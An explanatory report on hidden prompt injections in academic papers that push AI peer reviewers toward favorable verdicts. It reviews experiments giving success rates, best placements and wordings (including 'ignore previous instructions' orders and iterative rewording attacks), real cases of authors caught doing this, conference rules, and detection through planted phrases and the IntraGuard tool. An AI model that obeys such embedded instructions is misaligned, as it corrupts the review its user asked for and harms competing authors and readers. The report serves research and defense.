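Many reviewers upload a PDF to a chatbot. *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) tested this method in 5,600 trials with the standard web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, using papers from before November 2022. ChatGPT and Gemini followed the hidden instructions 78% and 86% of the time, respectively. These figures cover five kinds of instruction, including requests to refuse the review or insert a particular phrase, so they don't measure how often the verdict changed.

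In Torrielli's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (2025), hidden instructions to write a positive review succeeded in 92.9% of trials with ChatGPT and 85.6% with Gemini. Instructions to write a negative review succeeded in 52.8% and 79%, respectively. The negative figures may be better evidence of the instructions' effect, because chatbots tend to praise papers anyway. Torrielli compared the tone of the manipulated reviews with that of human reviews of the same papers, so the study doesn't show how positive the chatbots' reviews would have been without the hidden text.

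In 2025, Keuper found that ChatGPT could read hidden text in both white and tiny type, but Gemini's web version could read neither. Torrielli and colleagues later got Gemini to follow white text most of the time. Gemini may have changed quickly between the tests, or the results may depend heavily on the file.

### Position, repetition and wording

The effect of hidden text depends on where it sits in the paper, and the most effective position differs between models. Li, Xiong and colleagues tested four positions with Gemini-3-Flash on about 80 low-scoring papers from ICLR 2023. Scores rose for 91% of papers with the instruction at the bottom, 73% with it at the top, and 58% with it in the middle or a quarter of the way through.

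Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite pattern in the grading test. Text at the beginning or in the middle raised its grades, while text at the end had little or no effect. In the chatbot trials, text at the beginning was more effective than text at the end, by about 14 percentage points for ChatGPT and 10 for Gemini. Anyone screening papers for hidden instructions therefore has to check the whole document.

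Repeating the hidden instruction didn't make it more effective. With Gemini-3-Flash, one copy raised the scores of 58% of papers, while three to nine copies raised the scores of 47% to 52%.

Wording had the largest effect. A request for a perfect score worked on every paper, while a request to leave out negative points worked on 37%. A plain request for a positive review succeeded more often (85%) than the same request preceded by an order to ignore all previous instructions (73%), but that difference is only about nine papers and could be partly chance.

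The best wording for one model can also fail on another. *Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) copied four hidden texts word for word from real manuscripts and placed them on the last page of 100 ICLR 2025 submissions. Each model reviewed every paper three times. The table gives the mean ratings out of 10.

| Hidden text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
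| None | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions and be positive | 6.92 | 7.73 | 5.78 |
| Advice that a language model should accept the paper | 7.07 | 7.99 | 6.55 |
| Both, plus an order to leave out negatives | 8.94 | 9.86 | 5.93 |
| Detailed outline for a favorable review | 7.71 | 8.45 | 6.97 |

The combined text raised DeepSeek's scores almost to the top of the scale but barely changed GPT-5's. GPT-5 responded most to the outline, which looks like guidance for reviewers, and least to the two texts that begin by telling it to ignore its instructions. This fits the argument by Ye and colleagues that models learn to recognize familiar attacks without recognizing where a text comes from. The pattern doesn't hold for Gemini and DeepSeek, which both responded most to the combined text.

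Zhou and colleagues also let a model rewrite the hidden text up to three times, using the AI review from the previous round as feedback. The average rating rose above 9.7 from Gemini and DeepSeek but reached only about 7 from GPT-5. A resistance rate measured with one fixed sentence therefore probably overstates how well a model would resist an author who tries several wordings.

### Review systems and newer models

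Conferences and companies are building review systems that use several model calls, and these can respond to hidden text differently from a single chatbot. In *Beyond Imitation*, an October study led by the AI company Sakana AI, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) added hidden text after the conclusions of 50 rejected papers and tested four such systems on them. A separate model estimated a score from each review so that the systems could be compared.

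On this estimate, the score from the simplest system, which shortens the paper and writes a basic review, rose from 6.9 to 9.3. The score from Sakana's own system, which works through the paper in several passes before writing the review, rose from 7.3 to 8.0. The score that Sakana's system itself gave rose only from 6.44 to 6.70.

Although the average change was small, the standard deviation of the system's own scores tripled, from 0.67 to 2.10. Teo and colleagues read the reviews and concluded that the hidden text had strongly influenced all four systems. Sakana's system detected the text in 8 of the 50 cases and usually treated it as a severe ethical violation. These heavy penalties would partly offset large increases when the scores were averaged. The researchers attribute the detections partly to the system receiving each paper as both text and page images, because the hidden words don't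 appear in the images.

The newest model in the 12-model benchmark dates from May 2026. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) tests later models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but it varies visible rhetoric and uses no hidden text. Based on their system cards, even newer models such as GPT-6 Astra would probably resist crude hidden commands better than the models above. But GPT-5's response to the outline shows that a model that resists blunt commands can still accept plausible reviewing guidelines.

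### From a changed review to a changed decision

Simulations have firmly established that simple hidden text can control the verdicts of many older and smaller models and of some recent ones. Telling the model to be strict or to disregard such text does not reliably prevent this. None of these experiments followed a manipulated paper beyond the AI's review to an editor's decision.

There is good evidence that the AI tools reviewers use can read hidden text and act on it. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the organizers of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, planted hidden instructions in submissions and caught hundreds of reviewers who were misusing language models. Those instructions were designed to reveal AI use, so the cases don't show that hidden text can raise a paper's score or get it accepted.

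Hidden text can change a decision only if at least one reviewer gives the paper to an AI tool, the tool passes the text to the model, the model follows it, and the reviewer keeps the resulting score. Torrielli cites estimates that 15% to 21% of reviews at major AI conferences are AI-assisted or fully generated. If AI use were spread evenly and independently across reviews, a paper with four reviewers would have a 48% to 61% chance of getting at least one such review. The chance of an AI-assigned score must be lower, because many reviewers use AI only to polish their own comments.

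The other reviewers' scores then dilute the effect. Suppose four reviewers would have given a paper 5, 5, 6 and 4, for a mean of 5. If the second reviewer uses a chatbot and hidden text raises that score to 7, the mean becomes 5.5. This could get a borderline paper accepted but not a clearly weak one. An editor who reads the reviews may also discount a glowing one that ignores problems the others found. With only two reviewers, the same two-point rise would raise the mean by one point.

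The simulations can't show how often this happens. Conferences are in the best position to measure it because they hold the submitted files, individual scores and final decisions. They could compare the scores in suspected AI reviews with those in human reviews of the same papers, and check whether the gap is wider for papers that contain hidden instructions.

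## Hidden instructions found in academic papers, and the rules against them

On July 1, 2025, the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 papers on the preprint server arXiv. The authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. Most of the papers were in computer science. *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Nikkei's description of the instructions as one to three sentences long and in white or extremely small type.

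The papers were public, so other people could look for more. On July 7, Lin searched arXiv for a common phrase and its variants, found 18 papers and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Papers | What the hidden text asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | Praise only; in two papers, also silence about weaknesses |
| Acceptance | 3 | A recommendation to accept, citing the paper's contributions, rigor and novelty |
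| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
| Detailed outline | 3 | A full plan for the review, with strengths to stress and small weaknesses to mention |

The outline is the most carefully designed of the four. It lists weaknesses that an author can easily fix, such as unclear wording or figure formatting, and includes an instruction for the model to present them as minor. An editor would probably find such a review more believable than one containing only praise.

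Many of the authors seem to have copied the text, since seven of the papers contain the same two sentences. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025) traces the practice to a social media post from November 2024, and the dates in Lin's list fit that account. Six of the 18 papers first went online before that month, but Lin found the hidden text in a second or third version of each. The other twelve first appeared between January and June 2025.

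The authors who responded publicly disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. An associate professor at KAIST who co-authored one of the papers called the hidden text inappropriate because it encourages positive reviews even though the review process prohibits AI, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Researchers caught embedding hidden AI prompts to sway research reviewers*. The Korea Daily's *AI Command Manipulation Exposed in Papers from Washington, Columbia, KAIST* reports that the professor planned to withdraw the paper and that KAIST promised guidelines on AI use. A co-author at Waseda defended the text as a way to counter "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Satoshi Tanaka, a research integrity expert at Kyoto Pharmaceutical University, called that defense a "poor excuse" in comments reproduced by infoDOCKET's *Report Hidden AI Prompts in Academic Papers Spark Concern About Research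 Integrity* (2025).

### Two cases from November 2026

In July 2025, Lin found no hidden instructions on four other preprint servers or in published, peer-reviewed papers. By November 2026, Taylor & Francis had retracted a published article from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* that contained instructions to an AI reviewer. According to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026), the publisher concluded that the article had breached its editorial policies.

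*Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026) reports that the five authors, all at Northeast Forestry University in China, confirmed that they had put the text into a revised version of the manuscript. It was in white one-point type in the data-availability statement, a routine passage about where other researchers can get the data. Authors usually revise a manuscript after a first round of reviews, so these authors may have been targeting the second round. The text stayed in the file through publication, which suggests that nobody at the journal compared the text layer with the visible page. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University, raised the matter publicly.

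The other case came from Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who looks for problems in published research. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that he searched Google Scholar for hidden instructions out of curiosity and opened a preprint from the results. He searched the PDF for "ignore" and zoomed in on the match, a tiny text box inside a figure, with letters the same color as the graph around them. The hidden instruction was to write a review that was balanced but ultimately good, a more modest request than those of 2025. The journal's version of the paper doesn't contain the text box.

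Lin had suggested that the 2025 cases were all on arXiv either because the tactic was new and hadn't spread yet, or because it depended on the skills and culture of computer science. The biomechanics article supports the first explanation, though one article is weak evidence. The preprint that Brown found was on SSRN, one of the servers where Lin had searched and found no cases.

### What the counts say about how common this is

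All these numbers are minimums. Lin's and Brown's searches could find a paper only if it was public, a search engine had indexed its text, and the hidden words resembled a phrase the searcher already knew. Lin searched for requests for a "positive review," but Brown's preprint contained a request for a "good" one, so Lin's query could have missed it.

Hidden instructions matter in the copy of a paper submitted to a journal or conference, which is normally confidential. A preprint is usually the wrong file to check, because nobody decides whether to accept a paper on arXiv. For the 2025 papers, authors probably posted the file they had submitted without removing the hidden text. An author who deleted it before posting would leave no public trace.

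Counts of institutions are even less useful. Sherman (2025) notes in *Sneaky scientists* that a follow-up by *Nature* linked such papers to 44 institutions in 11 countries, compared with Nikkei's 14 in eight. *Nature* found 18 papers, only one more than Nikkei, so extra papers can't explain most of the difference. *Nature* may have counted the employer of every co-author.

Conference organizers can do better because they have the submissions. In a statement added to ICML's *Publication Ethics* on July 11, 2025, the organizers reported that a preliminary investigation had found "a handful" of cases among the accepted papers. They gave no exact number and no figure for rejected papers, so readers can't calculate how common hidden text was or compare the acceptance rates of papers with and without it.

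The searches suggest that the best-known phrases were rare in public papers in mid-2025. A search of a site with more than two million papers found 18 that contained them. The searches can't show whether the practice has grown since then, because more people have been looking and authors have had good reason to change their wording.

### The authors' defense

The Waseda professor's argument depends on three premises: that reviewers may not use AI, that hidden text affects only reviewers who break this rule, and that exposing them is legitimate. If all three hold, the hidden line looks more like a check on reviewers than an attempt to cheat.

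Whether reviewers may use AI depends on the venue. ICML forbade its 2025 reviewers to produce their reviews with language models. Lin reports that in July 2025 Elsevier and Cell Press prohibited AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. Lin also cites a study of the top 100 medical journals, of which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed some uses and 22% gave no guidance. According to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, ICML loosened its rule for 2026 and let reviewers use language models if the paper's authors consented. Authors tend to resubmit rejected papers elsewhere, so a hidden instruction written for a venue that bans AI can easily end up at one that allows it.

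The claim that hidden text affects only reviewers who break the rules holds up better than its critics suggest. Journals that let reviewers use AI often still forbid them to upload the manuscript. Lin says 91% of journals prohibit uploading, for reasons of privacy and intellectual property. If a reviewer's chatbot reads the hidden text at one of these journals, the reviewer has probably broken that rule.

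The claim fails where reviewers are allowed to use a model. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Shah, Gorman and Kamath, 2026) describes ICML's permissive policy for 2026, which lets a reviewer use a model to help understand a paper. That reviewer could give the model the file, ask for a summary and get a slanted one without breaking any rule. Hidden text can also affect software outside peer review, and Lin mentions plagiarism checks, citation indexes and automatic literature summaries.

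The harm also falls unfairly on people other than the reviewer who breaks the rule. That reviewer gets a finished review and loses nothing, but researchers with a competing paper may lose a place at the conference, and readers may get a weaker paper.

Few people object to exposing rule-breakers, and ICML's 2025 statement explicitly accepts hidden text meant to detect AI use. But a request for praise is a very poor way to detect it. Lin points out that a genuine trap would ask for something neutral or plainly wrong, such as a review of a different paper. All 18 papers in Lin's list asked for something that would benefit their authors.

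A positive review is weak evidence that a chatbot wrote it. Suppose that chatbots write 15% of reviews, that hidden text makes 90% of those positive, and that 30% of human reviews are positive. Out of 1,000 reviews, chatbots would write 135 positive ones and people would write 255, so the chance that a positive review came from a chatbot would be only about 35%. If the hidden text instead asked for an odd phrase that almost no human would write, finding that phrase in a review would make the author nearly certain that a chatbot wrote it. An author who asked for praise would also have to report a favorable review of their own paper to expose the reviewer.

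Lin's strongest objection is that the defense lets authors reinterpret the hidden text after the fact. An author can accept a good review if nobody notices the text and claim it was a test if somebody does.

### Self-defense as a better argument

Instead of claiming that they hid instructions to expose AI reviewing, authors can argue that they acted in self-defense, because they never agreed to let a machine judge their paper and may stop it from doing damage. AI reviews are common enough to worry about. A researcher told The Washington Post (*Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*) that perhaps one paper in ten gets at least one review from ChatGPT. Shah and colleagues report that 506 ICML reviewers in 2026 violated rules on AI use that they had explicitly agreed to. An author who suspects that a chatbot wrote a harsh review can rarely prove it, and the decision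 may stand.

The statistician Andrew Gelman told the newspaper that he found such a response understandable. Collu and colleagues, who tested hidden prompts on GPT-4o, describe three motives an author might have and don't treat every one as malicious.

This argument justifies blocking an AI review, but not manipulating it to praise the paper. An author who only wants to block the review could hide a request that the model refuse to write one. Suppose three human reviewers give a paper 5, 5 and 4, and a fourth reviewer uses a chatbot that would unfairly give it a 3. The mean would be 4.25. If the chatbot refuses and the editor goes ahead with three reviews, the mean is 4.67, which reflects only the human reviewers' scores. If a hidden instruction to praise the paper turns the 3 into an unfairly high 9, the mean rises to 5.75.

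ICML answers the authors by comparing hidden text to a bribe. Reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes, but an author who offers one is still guilty of misconduct. The comparison is imperfect, since a bribe can corrupt an otherwise honest reviewer, while hidden text works on one who has already handed some of the work to AI. But it does show that a reviewer's breach doesn't cancel the author's own duties. The KAIST co-author started from the same ban on AI as the Waseda professor, but concluded that the ban made the hidden text worse.

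### What the rules prohibit and who enforces them

ICML and ICLR, the two machine-learning conferences with the most explicit rules, punish attempts to manipulate reviews with hidden text, even if the text had no effect. Lin takes the same position. ICML's current rule is in its *Peer-review Ethics*, and ICLR's is in its policies for 2026.

| Venue | What it prohibits | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
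| ICML, 2025 | Hidden text intended to get a favorable review from a language model | The organizers, who reported cases to the Oversight Committee and the Board | No desk rejections of the accepted papers found |
| ICML, 2026 | Text inserted to manipulate language models | Program chairs, integrity chair or Oversight Committee | Possible rejection of all papers by the same authors |
| ICLR, 2026 | A hidden request for a positive review | ICLR, under its Code of Ethics | Possible rejection of the authors' submissions |
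| Taylor & Francis, 2026 | A breach of its editorial policies | The publisher | Retraction of the article |

A desk rejection is a rejection without a full review, or one that overrides the reviews. ICML's organizers considered it for the accepted papers in which they found hidden instructions in 2025, but judged it too severe because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably made travel arrangements. They contacted the authors instead, a lenient response that let the offenders benefit from being discovered late. Taylor & Francis, by contrast, retracted a paper that was already in print.

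For 2026, ICML made the possible penalty much harsher. If one paper contains a forbidden instruction, the conference may reject every paper by any of its authors, even if some of them didn't know about it. Agarwal and colleagues call these "cascading" desk rejections and warn group leaders in particular. If a professor co-authors ten submissions, each with a different student, and one student hides an instruction, ICML could reject all ten, including the papers of the nine students who had nothing to do with it.

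That is hard on the nine students, but a penalty limited to one paper would be a weak deterrent. Suppose the offending paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, hidden text would raise it to 30%, and the professor's other nine papers have a 25% chance each. If ICML rejected only the offending paper, the trick would increase the expected number of acceptances whenever the chance of getting caught was below 33%. If ICML rejected all ten, that threshold would fall to about 4%. For a student with a single submission, the threshold is 33% under both rules. This may be why the program chairs direct their warning at group leaders, who have the most papers at risk and can check their students' files.

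The rule also deals with a problem of proof. Anyone can find the hidden text in the file, but the file doesn't show which author put it there. If ICML had to identify the person responsible, each co-author could blame another.

ICML uses software to look for hidden instructions. For 2026, it asks reviewers to report anything suspicious and review the rest of the paper as normal, which keeps the decision about misconduct separate from the scientific assessment. The conference also collects the names of people who violate its ethics rules and may share them with other conferences and journals that ask. Without such sharing, an author could send the paper to another venue.

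ICLR, by contrast, treats hidden text that leads to a positive AI-written review as collusion between the author and the reviewer, and holds both accountable. The author asked for a favorable review and received one, and the reviewer is responsible for whatever the model wrote. If the text doesn't work, the author has still attempted collusion. "Collusion" is a strange term here, because the reviewer may not know that the author asked for anything. But since both can be punished, neither can use the excuse that the other broke the rules first.

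### Journals and research-integrity bodies

Much of the published journal policy covers how reviewers may use AI and doesn't directly address what authors may hide from reviewers. The editorial policies that Taylor & Francis cited were enough to support a retraction. But according to a survey of 194 researchers, reviewers and editors, summarized by Tomorrow's Publisher, existing misconduct rules don't clearly cover attempts to manipulate an AI system.

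In 2025, Lin urged publishers and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, to explicitly prohibit hidden instructions. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted in September that guidelines in South Korea ban hidden prompts and restrict the use of AI.

Preprint servers can do less than journals or conferences because they have no acceptance to revoke. The KAIST co-author's plan to withdraw a paper from arXiv was voluntary. The preprint Brown reported contains the instruction but the published article doesn't, so the journal has nothing to correct in the article. The editors could open the submitted files to see whether the reviewers received the text box. Brown reported the preprint on PubPeer, a website for public comments on papers, which can alert editors but can't impose penalties.

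### Cases the rules don't settle

Whether hidden text counts as manipulation or detection depends on what the author intended, and ICML has had to clarify the distinction. Its 2026 ethics rules forbid "any attempts at prompt injection," which could include text meant to expose AI use. On February 14, 2026, more than two weeks after the deadline for papers, ICML added that it would not penalize text meant merely to detect AI use by reviewers. The word "merely" should exclude from this exemption an instruction that asks for both an odd phrase and a high score. A request that the model refuse to review the paper is harder to classify, because it manipulates the model without seeking a favorable verdict and may or may not count as detection.

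Reviewers also can't always tell who inserted the text, because some conferences now plant instructions of their own. An AI researcher told The Transmitter that reviewers who don't know this might reject more papers. The NeurIPS committee has been telling reviewers who notice text it planted not to penalize individual papers. ICML tells reviewers to report such text and carry on with the review, which would also protect innocent authors if reviewers follow the instruction.

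ICML's rule covers text inserted "with the intention to manipulate" a model and doesn't require the text to be hidden. Read broadly, it could apply to an abstract that an author has openly rewritten to get a better review from an AI. Yet Agarwal and colleagues also announced plans to let authors get feedback on drafts from an advanced language model before the deadline, which invites authors to revise their papers in response to a model's comments.

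ICLR's account of collusion is hard to apply when the conference itself runs the AI reviewer, as at AAAI's 2026 conference. The account needs a human reviewer who is responsible for the model's output, and without one it is unclear with whom the author would be colluding. ICML's definition handles this case better because it concerns the text and the author's intent, whoever operates the model. The authors' defense that they were exposing reviewers who broke the rules also largely disappears, since no reviewer has broken one. Authors may still object to having a machine judge their paper. ICML addresses this objection by asking for consent when the reviewers are human, and a venue that runs its own AI reviews would have to decide whether to offer authors the same choice.

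## Hidden instructions that conferences plant to catch AI-written reviews

In March 2026, ICML announced that it had rejected 497 papers because some of their authors had agreed not to use language models when reviewing other people's work, then submitted reviews containing two phrases planted to detect such use. The conference had hidden an instruction in the PDFs it sent to reviewers, asking any language model that read the file to include both phrases in its output. Planted detection phrases work because language models can follow instructions hidden in a paper, which is also why an author's hidden request for praise can work.

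### From a random phrase to a flagged review

ICML adapted a method from *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). For each review, the organizers pick a phrase at random from a long list and hide text in the PDF asking for that phrase in the review. A reviewer who gives the PDF to a chatbot and submits its answer as the review will probably include the phrase, while one who reads the paper and writes the review has no reason to use it. The organizers then search each review for its assigned phrase.

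Rao and colleagues tested three types of phrase on four models that are now dated, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The phrases were an invented citation made from a common surname and a year, a stock opening such as "This paper examines the key issue," and a rare technical term. When the request was in white text, the models included the invented citation in 98.6% of reviews on average. The technical term was less reliable, with success rates from 45% for OpenAI's o1-mini to 95% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

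A reviewer might also ask a second model to reword the review. The invented citation survived rewording in 94% to 100% of cases, while the stock opening never did. But a reviewer who checks the references will find that the cited work doesn't exist and can delete the citation.

### Limiting the risk of even one false accusation

Rao and colleagues choose the phrase for the hidden instruction at random. Human reviewers don't know which phrase the organizers drew, so the organizers can calculate the risk of a false match without assuming anything about how people write. If a conference looked for a chatbot's typical style instead, it would keep accusing anyone who happens to write that way.

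Suppose the list has *K* phrases and an honest review happens to contain *c* of them. The organizers were equally likely to assign any phrase on the list, so the chance of a false flag is *c*/*K*. For a review that contains five phrases from a list of 1,000, the chance is 0.5%. A conference with 50,000 such reviews would falsely flag about 250 of them.

The number to control is therefore the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false flag among all the reviews. It can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities:

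family-wise error rate ≤ (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / *K*,

where *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the counts for the *n* reviews.

The usual way to limit this rate, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk equally among the reviews. Keeping the overall risk below 5% across about 10,000 reviews would limit each review's risk to one in 200,000. But with a list of 110,000 citations, even a review that contains only one of them has a risk of one in 110,000. That exceeds the limit, so the organizers could never flag anything.

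Rao and colleagues' test uses the actual counts instead. The organizers count how many phrases from the list appear in each review, without looking at which phrase they assigned to it. Most reviews contain none of the phrases and add nothing to the risk of false accusations. If the total is low enough, the organizers can flag every review that contains its assigned phrase. If it is too high, they set aside the reviews with the most matches, or the most common phrases, until the total falls below the limit. They can't flag anything they have set aside, so a poor list leads to missed violations rather than false accusations.

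Rao and colleagues tried this on 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, written before ChatGPT existed, and added 100 AI-written reviews with planted phrases.

| Type of phrase | Phrases on the list | Matches in the human reviews | Expected false flags if organizers flag every assigned match | AI reviews found with the overall risk limited to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 109,989 | about 320 | 0.003 | 100 of 100 |
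| Stock opening | 1,200 | about 120 | 0.1 | 6 of 100 |
| Rare technical term | 1,000 | about 45,700 | 46 | 0 of 100 |

The test produced no false positives with any of the three types, but it was useful only with the citations. The average review contained more than four of the supposedly rare terms.

### The odds and the results at ICML 2026

ICML's list contained 170,000 phrases, and the organizers drew two for each paper. The number of possible pairs is

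170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion.

A human review that contains exactly two phrases from the list has a one in 14.4 billion chance of matching the assigned pair. Shah and colleagues put the family-wise error rate at 0.0001, or one in 10,000, across the roughly 53,000 reviews in which ICML had banned language models. By the formula above, that rate allows for an average of 27 pairs per review, about as many as eight listed phrases would form. The stated rate therefore doesn't depend on honest reviewers avoiding the listed phrases.

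The calculation covers only reviews flagged by coincidence. A review could also be flagged because the reviewer found the hidden text and quoted it to the organizers, so a person checked every flagged review to rule this out.

The ban applied to reviewers under ICML's conservative policy, who couldn't use a language model at any stage. Under the permissive policy, reviewers could use one to understand the paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. Shah and colleagues say that ICML didn't assign the conservative policy to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive one. The reviewers who broke the ban had therefore agreed to it and could have asked for the other policy.

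ICML found both planted phrases in 795 reviews by 506 of these reviewers. It deleted those reviews, and it also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors who had to review because they submitted a paper. ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 weren't reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so their violations didn't lead to rejections.

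### Why the count is a lower bound

Planted phrases can fail at the same points as an author's hidden text, and they also fail if the reviewer removes either one from the review. In ICML's tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. The reviewer's own behavior probably accounts for many more missed cases. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a list of weaknesses and rewrites it in their own words breaks the rule undetected. The method was also public for almost the whole review period, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it may catch only the most careless reviewers.

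*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, by Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), who include several ICML organizers, suggests that ICML's planted phrases missed many violations. The phrases flagged only 1.5% of reviews under the conservative policy, but 22.5% of reviewers under that policy admitted in an anonymous survey to using a language model, even though the survey excluded the people ICML had caught. Fewer than one in ten eligible reviewers responded, so the 22.5% may not be representative. Results from the AI-text detector Pangram also suggest widespread use, since it classified only about half of a sample of reviews of conservative-policy papers as fully human-written. Such detectors often flag human writing that a model has polished, but the conservative policy prohibited that too.

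The same phrases appeared in 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, and ICML didn't penalize those reviews. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under that policy said they had used a model. Checking for the phrases therefore seems to catch reviewers who copy a model's output but miss nearly everyone who uses one in other ways.

It is unclear whether stricter enforcement would change which papers get in. Kim and colleagues report an experiment in which ICML took papers whose authors accepted either policy and randomly moved 10% of them to the conservative one, which banned AI. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it moved and 26.5% of the others, and the mean scores were almost identical. Pangram classified 59% of sampled reviews as human-written for the papers that moved and 37% for the rest, so the ban did change behavior. But many reviewers ignored it, and reviews written entirely without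 AI could still lead to different decisions. Since the experiment doesn't show that the ban improves decisions, the best argument for enforcing it is that ICML had promised some authors a review without AI.

### NeurIPS reviewers find the hidden text

NeurIPS used planted phrases for its December 2026 conference and met more public resistance. According to The Transmitter, the phrases included "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper." The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) forbids reviewers to share submissions with any language model that NeurIPS hasn't approved, and forbids authors to use prompt injections.

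Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, and doing so revealed some of the hidden instructions. He initially rejected the first paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He changed his mind only after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it on Reddit. A reviewer with only one such paper might not have realized the mistake.

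Auer argued that a trap that "presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship" peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in the organizers' copy of her own. She called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the bigger problems of peer review unsolved, and said reviewers get too much blame because they are the most visible part of the system.

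Shah, who led the ICML effort and shared its method with NeurIPS, replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible." He said researchers had shown overwhelming support because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI-written reviews. This is his impression as an organizer rather than a survey result, but ICML's results show that the problem is real. Auer's objection is weaker when a conference applies the same check to every reviewer, because the conference accuses nobody until the check finds something.

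The statistics are a more serious concern. The reported NeurIPS phrases are ordinary English, and Atito saw the same instruction in several papers. If the phrases were also the same, the guarantee from random selection wouldn't apply, and NeurIPS would have to estimate how often people write them naturally. Ma and colleagues did this for another pair, "In summary" and "Specifically," and found both in 0.05% of 90,034 ICLR reviews. At that rate, a conference with 50,000 honest reviews would falsely flag about 25. Longer phrases reduced the rate to almost zero. The NeurIPS organizers told The Transmitter that they couldn't discuss the details "without eroding the effectiveness of this intervention," so outsiders can't check their error rate.

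### IntraGuard

Chatbots sometimes discard hidden text, and reviewers can remove it. Ma and colleagues designed IntraGuard to make both harder. It spreads many differently worded instructions through the existing text of the PDF, so software can't remove them just by deleting repeated passages or recently added objects. A conference can use one version to tell the chatbot to refuse the review or show a warning, or another to ask it to include planted phrases.

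From January to March 2026, Ma and colleagues tested IntraGuard through the websites of five chatbots, using 120 papers from 12 conferences and journals. The table shows the results for the best of three placements, which puts the hidden text beneath the paper's ordinary lines.

| Chatbot and model | Refused or gave a warning | Included the planted phrases |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.1 | 60% | 100% |
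| ChatGPT, GPT-5.2 | 40% | 42% |
| SuperGrok, Grok-4.1 | 62% | 78% |
| Qwen Chat, Qwen3-Max | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen Chat, Qwen3.5-Plus | 91% | 100% |
| Kimi, Kimi-K2.5 | 97% | 92% |
| Doubao, Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 85% | 82% |
| Average | 76% | 84% |

The same tests also tried a simpler placement modeled on Rao and colleagues' work, with invisible text at the bottom of the last page. It made chatbots refuse only 5% of the time and include a planted phrase 16% of the time, far below the 98.6% that Rao and colleagues measured for invented citations. These tests used newer chatbots and different phrases, and some of the chatbots discarded the invisible text. ICML reported compliance rates of over 80%, but the 16% doesn't contradict them because ICML used a somewhat different, unpublished placement.

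IntraGuard takes about one second per paper, and the modified pages looked the same as the originals in six PDF readers and browsers. The best placement slightly interferes with copying text from the page.

However, its planted phrases survived in only 5 of 36 tests, all run on Doubao, when Ma and colleagues had a chatbot reword the finished review. A model readily replaces a stock phrase like "In summary" but is more likely to keep a citation, because it looks like a fact. The warning version usually still worked because there was no review to reword. Both versions failed in every test when the user gradually led the chatbot toward a review over several messages. They also don't work on a chatbot that reads a PDF only as images of its pages.

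### What separates an organizer's hidden text from an author's

The most important difference between hidden instructions is whether they favor a verdict. A request like the one in Retraction Watch's headline, "Give this paper a good review," does and is therefore an attempt at manipulation, while a request for a neutral phrase is not. A conference that planted requests for harsh reviews to punish reviewers who use AI would be manipulating verdicts just as much as an author who asks for praise.

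Even neutral text can have side effects. Auer nearly penalized an innocent paper, and some models in earlier tests penalized papers in which they detected hidden text. A chatbot that reacts this way may also leave out the planted phrases, so the conference would not detect that the review was AI-written. Organizers could measure the effect on scores by planting text in a random half of the papers and comparing the two halves.

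The wording of a hidden instruction doesn't by itself show whether it is legitimate, because an author could also plant a neutral phrase. Conference organizers have the authority to set rules for reviewers and check that they are followed, and they normally have no stake in whether a particular paper is accepted. An author does have a stake. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes a frustrated researcher who turned to hidden prompts after a suspected AI review.

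A conference's authority over its reviewers doesn't automatically include the right to alter papers without telling their authors. Ma and colleagues compare planted text to plagiarism checks, which conferences run without asking each author for consent, but they still recommend that venues disclose the practice in their guidelines.

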